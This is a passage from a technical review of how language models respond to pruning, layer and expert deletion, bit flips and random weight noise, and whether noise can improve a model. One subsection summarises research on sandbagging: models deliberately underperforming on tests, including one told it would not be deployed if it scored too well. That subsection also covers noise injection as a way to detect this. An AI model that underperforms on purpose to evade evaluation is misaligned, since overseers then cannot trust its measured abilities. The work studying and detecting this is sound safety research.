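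Accuracy falls substantially when 60% of the weights are deleted, even with good methods for choosing which ones. *Symmetric Pruning of Large Language Models* (2025) evaluated LLaMA3-8B on seven tests. The intact model averaged 64.2%. With its smallest weights deleted, it averaged 35.7%, about the score expected from guessing. RIA, a more careful selection method, kept the average at 47.9%, but the model still lost more than half of its score above chance.

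Jaiswal, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Emergence of Essential Sparsity in Large Pre-trained Models*, define essential sparsity as the share of weights, smallest first, that can be deleted before deleting slightly more lowers performance by at least 1%. They put it at about 30–50% for several models, including roughly 40% for OPT-1.3B, but they fine-tuned these models on each task after the deletion. The figure therefore mostly describes how well a pruned model can learn a task. *Prune Gradually, Adapt Sparsely* reports that deleting the smallest 50% of OPT-1.3B's weights without any training gives a perplexity of 1,818, compared with 18 for the Wanda pruning method. Jaiswal and colleagues did test one larger model, Vicuna-7B, without fine-tuning, and report that it too could lose a large share of its small weights with no significant drop on MMLU.

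### Heads and neurons

Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026), in *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models*, compared random deletion with deletion by size, without retraining. They removed whole attention heads or neurons from the smallest GPT-2 model. A neuron here is one entry of the feed-forward block's expanded vector, together with the weights leading into and out of it. The intact model had a perplexity of 11.5 on a set of simple children's stories.

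| Parts deleted | 30% | 50% | 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads with the smallest weights | 23 | 41 | 84 |
| Random heads | 140 | 141 | 538 |
| Neurons with the smallest weights | 75 | 262 | 18,934 |
| Random neurons | 102 | 300 | 1,126 |

Faumi and Sumanathilaka found that removing 30% of a model's attention heads at random harmed it far more than removing 50% chosen by size. Removing 50% at random gave almost the same perplexity as removing 30% at random, which suggests that the choice of heads mattered more than the number. They used a single random seed, so another seed could give quite different results.

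Using size to choose which neurons to delete helped only a little, and at 70% deletion it did much more harm than choosing at random. This may be because the neurons were ranked by size across the whole model, which can remove almost all the neurons in some layers. Random deletion took an equal share from each layer, so every layer kept 30% of its neurons.

Perplexity also didn't reflect some serious damage. In one test, the model had to finish sentences with the right name. For example, a sentence that mentions Mary and John and then has John give someone a drink should end with "Mary". The intact model preferred the right name 94.8% of the time. Without the smallest 30% of its neurons, it did so 17.7% of the time, far below the 50% expected from guessing. The model missing a random 30% of its heads scored 36.4%, although its perplexity was almost twice that of the model missing neurons.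 Faumi and Sumanathilaka attribute the 17.7% to the loss of the largest neurons, but the method they describe deletes the smallest, so the cause remains unclear.

### Self-repair

Deleting part of a model often does less harm than its normal contribution would suggest, because later parts compensate for the loss, an effect called self-repair. The name-completion task illustrates this well because earlier research had identified 26 attention heads in GPT-2 that perform it. Heads called name movers copy the right name to the output. Negative name movers make that name less likely, which limits the model's confidence. Backup name movers contribute little unless the main ones are disabled.

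In the intact model, the right name's log-probability is on average 2.94 higher than the wrong name's, which makes the right name about 19 times as probable. The name movers add 3.58 to this lead, and the negative name movers subtract 2.09. If the name movers were removed and nothing else changed, the wrong name would lead by 0.63. But the negative name movers would then have less to counteract. If their contribution also fell to zero, the right name would keep a lead of 1.46 and be more than four times as probable as the wrong one, before counting anything the backup heads added.

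Normalization also helps a little. If deleting a part leaves a token's vector 10% shorter, the next normalization step scales up the rest by about 11%. This restores the vector's length but not the lost information.

Faumi and Sumanathilaka found signs of self-repair in a second task, in which GPT-2 has to complete a range of years with a year later than the first. After they deleted attention heads, one surviving head in the tenth of the twelve layers had a greater effect on the answer than before. But accuracy still fell from 94.0% to 53.5% when they deleted the half of the heads with the smallest weights, and to 1.0% when they deleted a random half.

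Backup parts can only help if they still receive useful input. When Faumi and Sumanathilaka deleted 30% of the heads at random in the name task, the backup name movers as a group began to favour the wrong name. The deletion had also removed earlier heads that detect the repeated name, so the surviving heads presumably copied the wrong one. Self-repair therefore works best when the damage is small and late in the model, but before the parts that can compensate for it. This matches the limited recovery from bit flips, where errors in the last few blocks did the most harm.

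All of this evidence comes from one small model and two narrow tasks. Faumi and Sumanathilaka didn't test larger models, which have more heads that could serve as backups.

### Whole layers

Removing a whole layer means passing its input straight to the next layer. This is possible because each layer only adds to the residual stream. If xₗ is a token's vector before layer l and fₗ is what that layer computes, then

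xₗ₊₁ = xₗ + fₗ(xₗ)

Deleting the layer removes fₗ(xₗ), the vector it adds to its input xₗ. The next layer then receives xₗ in place of xₗ₊₁, which matters little if the two vectors point in nearly the same direction. Suppose xₗ has length 100 and the layer adds a vector of length 10 at a right angle to it. The direction changes by about 6 degrees. If xₗ has length 5, as it might early in the model, the same addition turns it by about 63 degrees. Deleting an early layer also changes the inputs of more layers than deleting a late one.

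In *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024) measured, for each run of n consecutive layers, the angle between the vector entering the run and the vector leaving it. They deleted the run with the smallest angle. These runs were mostly in the deeper part of the model, but the last layer usually changed the vector a lot and had to stay.

Gromov and colleagues deleted layers from several models, then fine-tuned each model slightly to repair the join where the layers had been. As they deleted more layers, MMLU scores stayed nearly flat, then dropped sharply to the level of random guessing. The drop came at 45–55% of the layers for Llama-2 models, 35% for Mistral-7B, 25% for Phi-2 and 20% for Qwen models. Without fine-tuning, the scores followed a similar curve but fell somewhat earlier. Deleting 40% of the layers in Llama-2-70B removes 32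 of its 80 layers and roughly 27 billion weights. Deleting the same share of its weights at random would cause an error of about 63%, far more than models tolerate in the noise experiments.

The exact choice of layers seems to matter less than their general position. *Persistent Topological Features in Large Language Models* (2024) compared three ways of choosing layers, which often picked different layers but gave similar scores. However, when Gromov and colleagues deleted the deepest layers except the last, Llama-2-70B's scores fell quickly towards chance unless they fine-tuned it afterwards. This may be because some late blocks cancel the massive activations, so deleting those blocks would leave enormous values in the final vector.

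As soon as Gromov and colleagues deleted any layers, Llama-2-70B got worse at GSM8K mathematics problems and at HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible ending to a passage. They suggest that the shallow layers hold most of the knowledge that MMLU requires, while the deeper layers carry out more complicated reasoning. To test whether the length of the answers caused the decline, they had the model write out its reasoning before each MMLU answer, and its scores still stayed roughly flat as they deleted layers.

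That is fairly weak evidence against answer length as the cause. Writing out its reasoning lowered the intact model's MMLU score from about 69% to 43%, so damage could lower the score by only about 18 more points before it reached the guessing level of 25%. HellaSwag is also an odd test of reasoning. Its scoring normally compares the probabilities of whole endings, which makes it sensitive to small changes that would not alter a one-letter answer.

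Narrowing every layer can do much more immediate damage than removing some layers. In *Small LLMs* (2026), one model that lost half of its weights this way had a perplexity of 36,762 on ordinary text, about as bad as picking tokens uniformly at random from a typical vocabulary. After further training, it recovered to the level of other models that had lost half of their weights. Immediate damage is therefore a poor predictor of how easily training can repair a model.

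### Experts that a model can't lose

In a mixture-of-experts model, a small matrix called the router selects which experts (alternative feed-forward blocks) process each token. It scores every expert in the layer and converts the scores into proportions. The model runs only the few experts with the highest proportions, multiplies each one's output by its proportion and adds up the results. The other experts have no effect on that token, so one might expect such models to tolerate the loss of a few experts particularly well.

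Mixture-of-experts models tolerate losing experts, unless the lost experts include a super expert. In *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*, Su, Li and colleagues (2025) looked for these super experts, which are experts in the early layers whose down-projections produce extremely large outputs. They then skipped them whenever the router chose them and, for comparison, did the same with an equal number of random experts.

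| Model | Super experts skipped | Average score | Average, random experts skipped | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x7B | 1 of 256 | 67.8 → 49.4 | 67.8 | 3.84 → 6.23 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 2 of 1,782 | 60.3 → 43.9 | 60.3 | 6.31 → 10.75 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, direct answers | 3 of 6,144 | 70.2 → 55.0 | 70.4 | 8.70 → 59.86 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, long reasoning | 3 of 6,144 | 69.4 → 4.0 | 69.3 | 8.70 → 59.86 |
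| DeepSeek-R1, long reasoning | 10 of 15,677 | 75.6 → 1.8 | 75.5 | 3.33 → 5.18 |

When the models answered directly, their mathematics scores fell the most. Qwen's score fell from 89.6% to 42.4% on GSM8K, but only from 79.5% to 76.1% on ARC-Easy science questions. The models that reason at length did much worse, although their tests were harder. DeepSeek-R1 solved 79.3% of the AIME 2024 problems when intact and none without its super experts. On MATH-500, the damaged models repeated themselves in nearly every answer until they reached the length limit.

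This failure was hard to predict from DeepSeek-R1's perplexity, which rose from 3.33 to 5.18. That means the typical probability of the right token fell from 30% to 19%, and many models keep most of their abilities after a drop of that size. But perplexity is measured on correct text written by someone else, whereas a reasoning model has to continue from its own output, where one repetition makes the next more likely.

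Super experts, like super weights, matter because they create the massive activations that attention relies on. In Qwen, one expert in each of three consecutive layers adds to these activations. When Su and colleagues skipped all three experts, the massive activations vanished and the first token lost around 90% of the attention it normally receives.

The random comparison shows that three ordinary experts hardly matter, but not how many a model could lose. Deleting the experts that the router chooses least often is an unreliable way to find out. *Efficient Expert Pruning for Sparse Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (2024) reports that this method did poorly on most tests and often made models collapse when it removed many experts. Super experts may be part of the reason. The router gives them exceptionally high scores for the first token but not for most others, so a super expert could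 be essential for only one token in a text of 2,000. Ranking experts by how often the router chooses them would then make it look unimportant.

### The odds of deleting a critical weight

Suppose a model has k critical weights and an experimenter deletes a random share f of all its weights. Each critical weight survives with probability 1 − f, and all of them survive with probability (1 − f)ᵏ. The chance of deleting at least one is therefore

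1 − (1 − f)ᵏ

The table goes up to six critical weights, the most that Yu and colleagues found in any model.

| Share deleted | 1 critical weight | 3 critical weights | 6 critical weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.6% |
| 1% | 1% | 3.0% | 5.9% |
| 10% | 10% | 27% | 47% |
| 30% | 30% | 66% | 88% |

The formula doesn't include the model's size. A larger model has more harmless weights, but deleting 1% of its weights also means deleting more weights in total.

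The formula assumes that each weight is deleted independently with the same probability, which is wrong if the experimenter deletes whole rows, heads or layers. If all six critical weights were in one row, deleting 1% of the rows would have a 1% chance of removing any of them, instead of 5.9%, but it would remove all six together. Deleting the smallest weights almost eliminates the risk, because super weights are much larger than typical weights.

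It also assumes that losing any one of the k weights is enough to break the model. This is uncertain for models with several super weights, because in most published tests researchers deleted all the known ones at once. If a model failed only after losing two particular weights, deleting 1% of its weights at random would have a 0.01% chance of breaking it, not 2%.

The value of k is uncertain too. If all nine of the spike-producing positions that Subramanian and colleagues found in OLMo-1B are critical, deleting 1% of the weights would break the model 8.6% of the time. If only the two they deleted are critical, the figure is 2%.

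The same formula applies to experts. Deleting 1% of the experts at random would remove at least one of Qwen's three super experts about 3% of the time, and at least one of DeepSeek-R1's ten about 10% of the time.

Critical weights are the main danger only when the deleted share is small. Deleting 10% of weights at random causes an error of about 32%, which would probably ruin the model even if every critical weight survived. Deleting 0.01% causes an error of only 1%, too small to notice on most tests. If the model has six critical weights, about six in 10,000 copies damaged this way would lose one and might collapse, while the others would work almost normally.

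## Can random changes to the weights improve a model?

Adding random noise to a model's weights can raise its score on a particular task, and in some models many different random changes do so. The largest published gains come from having dozens of noisy copies vote on each answer. Adding noise to the model's output scores instead of its weights works about as well. A single noisy copy that looks much better than the original often loses most of its lead on new questions.

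### Drawing, testing and combining copies

Developers normally improve a trained model by adjusting its weights over many further steps. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, tried random changes instead. Their method, RandOpt, makes 5,000 copies of a model and adds different absolute noise to all the weights of each one. The noise scale σ is 0.001, 0.002 or 0.003, which is roughly 5–15% of a typical weight. RandOpt tests every copy on the same 200 practice questions and keeps the best 50. These 50 then answer each new question, and RandOpt uses their most common answer.

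RandOpt raised Qwen2.5-3B's score on GSM8K from 79.8% to 87.1%. On Countdown, where the model must combine given numbers into an equation that reaches a target, Llama-3.1-8B rose from 10.8% to 63.6%. With the same amount of training computation, RandOpt mostly matched or beat standard reinforcement learning. That comparison favours RandOpt, because the models trained with reinforcement learning answered each question once, while RandOpt used 50 votes.

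Gan and Isola attribute the gains to what they call a thicket, the many slightly different weight settings that surround those of a large trained model. Each setting is better than the original at some tasks and worse at others. A small model has too few of these nearby for random guessing to find.

### How many copies do better?

Gan and Isola tested 500 noisy copies of each of several Qwen2.5 models, without voting. The noise had a σ of 0.005, about 25% of a typical weight. As model size grew from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, the share of copies that matched or beat the original rose from 0% to 64% on GSM8K and from 8% to 60% on Countdown.

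Most of this rise could be because noise damages larger models less. If noise changed some answers at random but left a model equally good on average, about half of the noisy copies would match or beat the original. The 60–64% for the largest model is only a little above that. The share of copies that beat the original by a fixed margin, such as 5%, also rose with size, which is stronger evidence of improvement.

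These shares probably don't carry over to more fragile abilities. Chen and colleagues found that noise of 0.005 cut Qwen2.5-7B's coding score by about half.

Gan and Isola also asked whether the same copies do well at everything. They ranked 500 copies on each of seven tasks and calculated

discordance = 1 − average correlation between the rankings for two tasks

The discordance is 0 if the copies rank in the same order on every task and 1 if the rankings are unrelated. It rose with model size, and Gan and Isola conclude that the copies are specialists. But it would also be close to 1 if the copies differed only in which questions they got right by luck. Negative correlations between the rankings would be better evidence that gains on one task come with losses on another, as would finding that each copy keeps its lead on new questions from the same task.

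### A small version with curves

Gan and Isola reproduced the effect in a small network that sees part of a curve and predicts how it continues, one value at a time. They drew 1,000 noisy copies with a σ of 0.002 and looked for ones that correctly continued a straight line. The result depended on what the network had learned before they added the noise:

- Without any training, the noise hardly changed the predictions, and no copy came close to the line.
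- After training on a mixture of curves, including waves, lines and steps, the original network continued the line badly. Its copies continued it in many different ways, and some were nearly right.
- After training only on straight lines, the original was already almost perfect, so noise could not improve it.

In the mixed case, the network's output seems not to be settled on one type of curve, and noise can shift it towards one type or another. In a further test, copies chosen for fitting some curves of one type also did better on new curves of that type, so the improvement was not just luck. The experiment suggests that varied training matters, but Gan and Isola leave open whether the same cause operates in language models.

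### Why the best copy needs new questions

The best of several hundred copies scores well partly by chance. Suppose 300 copies all have a true success rate of 60%, and each independently answers 32 questions. The standard deviation of their scores is √(0.6 × 0.4/32), or 8.7 percentage points. The highest of 300 such scores is typically about 2.9 standard deviations above the average, so the best copy would score around 85%. On new questions, it would score about 60%. Real copies give many of the same answers, which makes the effect smaller but doesn't remove it.

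Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, measured this selection bias for OLMo-3-7B on Countdown. Their best copy beat the original by 11 points on the questions used to select it, but by only 2.4 points on new ones. In a separate check on 200 new questions, a sample of the selected copies averaged 69.7%, compared with 69.4% for a sample of random copies. Selecting individual copies therefore gave almost no advantage on new questions. RandOpt's published scores avoid this bias because Gan and Isola measured them on separate test questions.

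In *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) applied a stricter test to 18 models. At each of several noise scales, they drew 300 noisy copies of each model, scored them on 32 questions and rescored the best 20 on 64 new ones. They counted a copy as an expert if it still wrote fluently and beat the original by at least 10 points on the new questions.

On GSM8K, they found experts in 12 of the 18 models. On average, 20% of the retested copies qualified, but the share was 87% for Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen3.5-9B, and at most 3% for ten of the models. Luck could explain a few per cent, but not 87%. If noise changed whether 16 of the 64 answers were right, and each change was equally likely to be a gain or a loss, about 4% of copies would pass the 10-point test by chance.

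These shares cover only the 20 best copies, so they can't be compared with the 64% of all copies that Gan and Isola report. They also don't follow model size closely. Only 12% of the retested copies of Qwen3.6-27B qualified, although that model is nine times as large as Qwen2.5-3B. A strong model may already score too high on school mathematics to gain 10 points.

Better copies were rare outside mathematics. Gröger and colleagues ran the same search for nine other behaviours, such as answering in French, writing like a pirate or copying the input. They found experts in only 12 of the 162 combinations of model and behaviour, and none for French or the pirate style.

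They attribute the difference to how precisely a model has to change to show a behaviour. For each behaviour, they trained one constant vector per layer and added it to the model's internal values for every input. They then rescaled and rotated these vectors to measure how much each could change before losing half its effect. Adding noise produced an expert in 17% of the quarter of combinations that allowed the most change, and in none of the quarter that allowed the least. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on only 12 successes.

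The better copies also resembled a model adapted by training in which GSM8K problems they solved. Of the problems that a better copy solved and the original didn't, the trained model solved 1.36 times as many as expected by chance. Noise therefore seems to bring out some of the same ability that training does.

### Noise on the output scores

Dufour and colleagues reproduced the RandOpt gains but dispute that better weights caused them. They left the model unchanged and added a random number to its final score for each token in the vocabulary. Each set of random numbers simulated one copy of the model and stayed the same for every token of every answer. As in RandOpt, they kept the 50 copies that did best on 200 questions and combined their answers by vote.

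A randomly changed copy of a model can score higher without reasoning any better if it consistently favours certain tokens. For example, if the grader accepts an answer only after a particular marker, a copy that favours that marker will gain on many questions. Selecting copies by their scores on practice questions can find such a copy because its preferences stay the same from one question to the next. Ordinary random sampling makes new random choices for every answer, so a sample's success on the practice questions doesn't help predict the result on the next question.

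The table shows part of their comparison, which used RandOpt's published code with 5,000 copies and 50 votes for both kinds of noise. The last column gives the result of a vote over 50 answers sampled from the unchanged model, with no selection. All figures are percentages.

| Model and task | One answer, no noise | Weight noise | Output noise | Ordinary samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B, Countdown | 66.6 | 91.8 | 91.6 | 92.0 |
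| OLMo-3-7B, GSM8K | 87.5 | 89.6 | 90.0 | 89.0 |
| OLMo-3-7B, MATH-500 | 51.0 | 70.0 | 72.7 | 67.3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, GSM8K | 81.0 | 87.9 | 87.6 | 88.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Countdown | 12.5 | 33.2 | 40.4 | 24.9 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, chemical reactions | 6.3 | 31.9 | 31.9 | 2.5 |

Across four models and seven tasks, the two kinds of noise differed significantly in only 6 of 28 comparisons. Output noise was better in three of these and worse in three, and it was never significantly worse on a reasoning task. In another experiment, adding noise to just one matrix in OLMo's first block gave at least 85% of the gain from adding it to the whole model.

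Voting alone can explain much of the improvement. If each copy gives the right answer 40% of the time and no single wrong answer more than 10% of the time, a vote of 50 independent copies will almost always be right, even if none of them is better than the original. Gan and Isola had also tried voting over ordinary samples, but it raised OLMo's Countdown score only from 64.8% to 66.8%. The 92.0% that Dufour and colleagues obtained suggests the earlier baseline was too weak, perhaps because its samples varied too little.

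Some gains don't reflect better performance. In the chemistry task, the model sorts reactions into ten classes, and 31.9% is exactly what it would score by always naming the most common class. Gan and Isola found that much of the improvement on GSM8K came from formatting. With a strict checker, 19.0 points of Qwen2.5-3B's gain came from problems it had already solved but answered in the wrong format, and 12.3 points came from problems it had got wrong. Voting could account for part of those 12.3 points.

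Even if the objection is right, the gains in benchmark scores are real, and selecting copies helps weaker models, as the Countdown result for Qwen2.5-1.5B shows. Dufour and colleagues say that their results don't rule out useful structure near the trained weights. Their language experiments stop at 7 billion parameters, while Gan and Isola found the largest share of good copies at 32 billion.

The noise scale also matters. Dufour and colleagues approximated the effect of weight noise as a shift in the output scores proportional to σ. This approximation correctly predicted 90% of the changes in OLMo's most probable token at σ = 0.001, but only 47% at 0.004 and 25% at 0.006. Gan and Isola counted good copies at 0.005, so their noise has effects that the approximation misses. The single-copy gains in Gröger and colleagues' retest can't come from voting, although better formatting could explain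 some of them.

### Noise as a test for withheld abilities

A model may also score badly because someone has instructed or trained it to, or because it has a reason to hide what it can do. Researchers call this sandbagging. *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (Tice, Kreer and colleagues, 2024) proposed detecting it by adding noise to the weights, on the idea that noise may disrupt the tendency to answer badly before it destroys the underlying ability.

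Researchers raised the noise level σ from 0 to 0.01 in steps of 0.0001, with five series of random draws, and divided the best score they found by the score without noise. The best score is partly luck, but they applied the same procedure to models that were trying to answer well, as a baseline. The average ratio was between 1.00 and 1.14 for those models and between 1.18 and 10.3 for models that withheld abilities.

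The highest ratios can be misleading. A ratio of 10.3 on the ARC science questions means that Phi-3-medium scored below 10% without noise, far less than the roughly 25% expected from guessing. Noise would have raised that score even if it only made the model guess instead of following its instruction to answer wrongly. The results on GSM8K are more convincing because guessing rarely solves those problems. The ratio there was 1.8 for Llama-3-8B, which was instructed to fail, and 5.0 for a model trained to do badly at math unless the prompt contained a password.

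In the most realistic case, Mistral Large, with about 120 billion parameters, was told to do its best but also given a note saying that it would not be deployed if it did too well at mathematics. Adding noise to its weights multiplied its score by 1.52. When the note instead warned against doing badly, noise multiplied the score by 1.08. Each figure comes from a single measurement.

Tice and colleagues assume that noise should almost never substantially improve a model that is already performing as well as it can. The 10-point gains that Gröger and colleagues found on new questions are hard to reconcile with this assumption, because they had no reason to think their models were deliberately underperforming. Gan and Isola also improved the base version of OLMo-3-7B, whose public training data and methods show no deliberate attempt to suppress its abilities. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*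 (2025) later found that noise sometimes raised scores, but unreliably, and could not distinguish deliberate underperformance from an ordinary failure to show an ability. A higher score under noise is therefore a reason to investigate a model, but it doesn't prove that the model was deliberately underperforming.

### Do better copies mean that noise is harmless?

Some randomly changed copies of a model can do better on one task even if noise is harmful overall. If a measure of success on that task varies smoothly with the weights, as the average log-probability of the right answers does, about half of all sufficiently small random changes improve it, unless its slopes at the trained weights are all zero. Training reduces the slopes of the average loss over all the training text, but the slopes for separate tasks can remain large if they cancel. For example, raising one weight might help with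 mathematics and harm translation by the same amount, leaving the average unchanged.

Averaged over many random changes to the weights, the gains and losses from these slopes cancel, but curvature still raises the loss on ordinary text. Many of the changed models can therefore be better at mathematics than the original, even though the typical one predicts text slightly worse.

Showing that noise does no harm requires looking at the average noisy copy, not the best one or a vote of 50. The random copies of OLMo-3-7B averaged 69.4% on Countdown, slightly above the original's 67.7% on the same 200 questions, a difference of only about three questions. This is some evidence that noise of 0.001 did no harm to that ability, which fits the basins found in other models at this scale.

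Noise, like rounding, can damage a model without changing its score. It may fix the format of some answers while making the model worse at mathematics. Counting reasoning errors and format errors separately would reveal the loss.

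## What makes one model more tolerant than another?

Larger models usually tolerate more noise in their weights, but they also have more bits that can flip. Training a model on more text without making it larger seems to make it more fragile. Adding noise during training can greatly increase tolerance, though researchers have shown this only in small language models. After training, rotating the weights removes most of the danger from unlucky bit flips.

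### Size

Chen and colleagues repeated their noise sweep on six Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. The smallest model's scores declined smoothly as the noise grew, so it had no clear basin. The 7-billion-parameter model had a distinct basin, and the 32-billion-parameter model's was nearly twice as wide.

Large models may tolerate more noise and damage because they have more weights than they need. Training may also contribute, since more text per weight seems to lower tolerance. If Alibaba trained all six models on the same text, the smallest had 64 times as much text per weight as the largest.

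Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *HPD*, added noise to Mamba models, which replace attention with a running summary of fixed size. They conclude that having more parameters buffers a model against noise. The table shows how much perplexity rose in models with a partly protected last block when they increased the noise scale from 0.01 to 0.05. They don't define the scale, but absolute noise of 0.05 would probably ruin models this small, so the scale is presumably relative to the weights.

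| Family | 130 million | 370 million | About 785 million | About 1.35 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba | 6.4% | 4.1% | 4.8% | 1.5% |
| Mamba-2 | 4.9% | 4.9% | 5.6% | 1.2% |

The largest model in each family was clearly the most tolerant, but there was no steady trend among the others.

Large models had no such advantage when Wen and colleagues flipped bits. Some larger models began to degrade at lower error rates than several smaller ones. The researchers conclude that size alone doesn't determine tolerance. Their evidence that the smaller models held up is fairly weak, because they say only that those models kept "non-zero performance", which could also be true of a badly damaged model.

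Both findings can hold because the two kinds of damage grow differently with size. Noise of a given relative size is no stronger in a larger model. At a fixed bit error rate, however, a model with eight times as many weights has eight times as many flips, and so eight times as many chances of an enormous weight. If N is the number of weights, p is the bit error rate and q is the chance that a flip in a top exponent bit breaks the model, then

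chance of surviving ≈ e^(−Npq)

Suppose p is 10⁻⁹ and q is 10%. A model with 1 billion weights survives 90% of the time, and one with 8 billion survives 45% of the time. To match the small model, the large one would need a q of 1.25%.

In Liu and Chen's int8 tests, Qwen2.5-7B had 18 times as many flips as Qwen2.5-0.5B and failed 17 times as often, but Llama-2-7B had almost seven times as many flips as Llama-3.2-1B and failed just as rarely. These ratios are rough, because three of the four models failed only once or twice in 1,000 trials. The difference between the two 7-billion-parameter models is much clearer. With almost the same number of flips, Qwen failed 34 times and Llama once, so something other than size must affect tolerance.

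### Training length

Chen and colleagues found that the basin of their 127-million-parameter model widened during training. They suggest that continuing to train a model after its loss has nearly stopped improving might still make it more robust.

*Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) reports the opposite for the 30-million-parameter model OLMo-30M. The researchers added Gaussian noise, scaled to the spread of the weights before training, to copies of the model trained on different amounts of text. The longer a copy had trained, the more the same noise raised its perplexity on C4, a large collection of web text. Fine-tuning on mathematics, code or general questions, with the same settings for every copy, also harmed the longer-trained copies more.

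More training can therefore make the noisy model worse even while it improves the intact one. For small noise, the formula for the average rise in loss gives

loss with noise ≈ L(D) + ½γ²T(D)

Here D is the amount of training text, L is the loss without noise, γ is the noise scale and T is the total curvature, adjusted for the initial spread of each weight. As D grows, L falls more and more slowly while T rises. The table uses invented numbers to show the effect.

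| Training | No noise | Noise γ | Noise 2γ | Noise 4γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 3.50 | 3.52 | 3.58 | 3.82 |
| Medium | 3.30 | 3.35 | 3.50 | 4.10 |
| Long | 3.20 | 3.30 | 3.60 | 4.80 |

With noise γ, the model trained longest is still the best. With 2γ, the model with medium training is best, and with 4γ, the model with short training is best. This matches the paper's finding that extra training starts to do harm sooner when the disturbance is larger.

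Experiments with rounding point the same way. *Scaling Laws for Precision* (2024) fits the rise in loss from rounding a finished model with

rise in loss = C × (Dᵃ / Nᵇ) × e^(−P/c)

where D is the number of training tokens, N is the number of weights, P is the number of bits per weight, and C, a, b and c are fitted constants. More text increases the damage, and more weights reduce it. If a and b are equal, only the ratio of tokens to weights matters. The exponential term fits the square law, since each extra bit divides the squared rounding error by about four. The paper also finds that there is a point beyond which more text raises the loss of the rounded model.

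Outlier weights might partly explain this result, but they can't be the only cause. According to Urdshals and colleagues, the rounding method in that paper sets its range by the largest weight. If long training produces a few larger weights, the steps become coarser for all the others. But Urdshals and colleagues' main experiment used the range that gave the lowest loss after rounding, and copies of the Pythia models from later in training still needed more permitted values.

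A more likely cause is that a model trained on more text uses more of each weight's precision. *Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs* (2024) supports this by comparing ordinary 16-bit models with versions of BitNet b1.58, which are trained with each weight limited to −1, 0 or 1. At 120 million parameters, BitNet gradually fell behind the ordinary model as training continued, while at 1.2 billion a noticeable gap appeared only after more training. This comparison shows how much a model can learn at low precision, which is related to, but different from, how well it tolerates damage after training.

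The conflict with the widening basin remains partly unexplained. As weights grow, noise of a fixed size could become relatively weaker, but this would apply to OLMo-30M too, which also received fixed-size noise. The two experiments may cover different stages of training. Chen and colleagues used an eightfold training budget, which is about 160 tokens per weight if the baseline is the commonly recommended 20. How width is measured could also matter. Noise barely changes the loss of an untrained model, which is already guessing, so the rise in loss from noise must grow early in training. A curve rescaled to run from the model's best loss to its worst can look wider even as that rise grows.

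Longer training probably makes a model of a given size more fragile. The evidence includes noise tests on a small model and rounding tests on models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. However, the longer-trained model usually still performs better if the damage is mild.

### Adding noise during training

Chen and colleagues tried to widen the basin directly with a method they call the Gaussian-augmented optimizer, or GO. Each training step works as follows:

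1. Draw a small batch of texts and, for each text, a random value for every weight, with σ = 0.01.
2. Add these values to the weights and compute the loss on the text.
3. Compute the slopes of the loss at the noisy weights.
4. Return to the original weights and use the slopes to update them.

The noise is removed after each step, but it still affects the gradients used to update the weights. Training therefore minimizes the average loss over noisy copies of the model, which favours weights where the loss has low total curvature.

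They compared GO with AdamW (the standard way of updating weights), sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) and continuous dropout on their GPT-2-sized model. SAM trains against a harmful change of length ρ instead of a random one. Continuous dropout multiplies the model's activations by random factors near 1 during training. The table shows the loss when they added absolute noise to the finished models.

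| Training method | No noise | 0.010 | 0.020 | 0.030 | 0.035 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 3.05 | 3.13 | 3.68 | 6.08 | 7.41 |
| SAM, ρ = 0.1 | 3.06 | 3.13 | 3.47 | 5.20 | 6.62 |
| SAM, ρ = 1 | 3.08 | 3.12 | 3.32 | 4.08 | 5.01 |
| Dropout, 0.1 | 3.06 | 3.10 | 3.25 | 3.87 | 4.97 |
| Dropout, 0.4 | 3.23 | 3.24 | 3.30 | 3.46 | 3.72 |
| GO, σ = 0.01 | 3.11 | 3.13 | 3.19 | 3.36 | 3.52 |

At the strongest noise, GO's loss rose by only 0.41, compared with 4.36 for AdamW. But GO was slightly worse without noise and only matched AdamW when the noise reached 0.010. In a longer run of 300,000 steps, the gap without noise shrank to 0.03. Weak dropout did best at 0.010 and had almost no effect on loss without noise. The best method therefore depends on how much damage the developer expects.

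Some of GO's gain may come from larger weights. Fixed-size noise has less effect on larger weights, and weights can grow without changing the model's output wherever a later normalization step cancels the increase. Repeating the test with noise scaled to the size of the weights would settle this.

GO also reduced forgetting when Chen and colleagues later fine-tuned the model on Alpaca. After the longer run, fine-tuning raised the loss on the original kind of text by 0.40 for GO and 0.55 for AdamW. Chen and colleagues argue that the harm from random noise sets an upper limit on the harm from well-meant fine-tuning, but their measurements contradict this when the two changes are equally large. Fine-tuning the GO model on C4 moved its weights a distance of about 4 and raised its loss from 3.11 to 6.69. Random noise moved the weights about 100 times as far and raised the loss only to 3.52.

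Noise tolerance doesn't reliably predict forgetting either. The model trained with weak dropout tolerated noise better than the AdamW model but forgot more on all four fine-tuning datasets.

### Training against the worst direction

Each SAM step takes about twice as much computation as a GO or AdamW step because SAM computes the slopes twice. It first computes them at the current weights and moves the weights a distance ρ in the direction that raises the loss fastest. It then computes the slopes again at that point and uses the new slopes to update the original weights.

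With ρ = 1, SAM's disturbance is less than a hundredth as long as GO's random noise, which has a length of about 113 in this model. SAM still gives some protection against random noise because its disturbance points in a far more harmful direction. GO protects better in this test, probably because it trains the model against the same kind of damage that the test applies.

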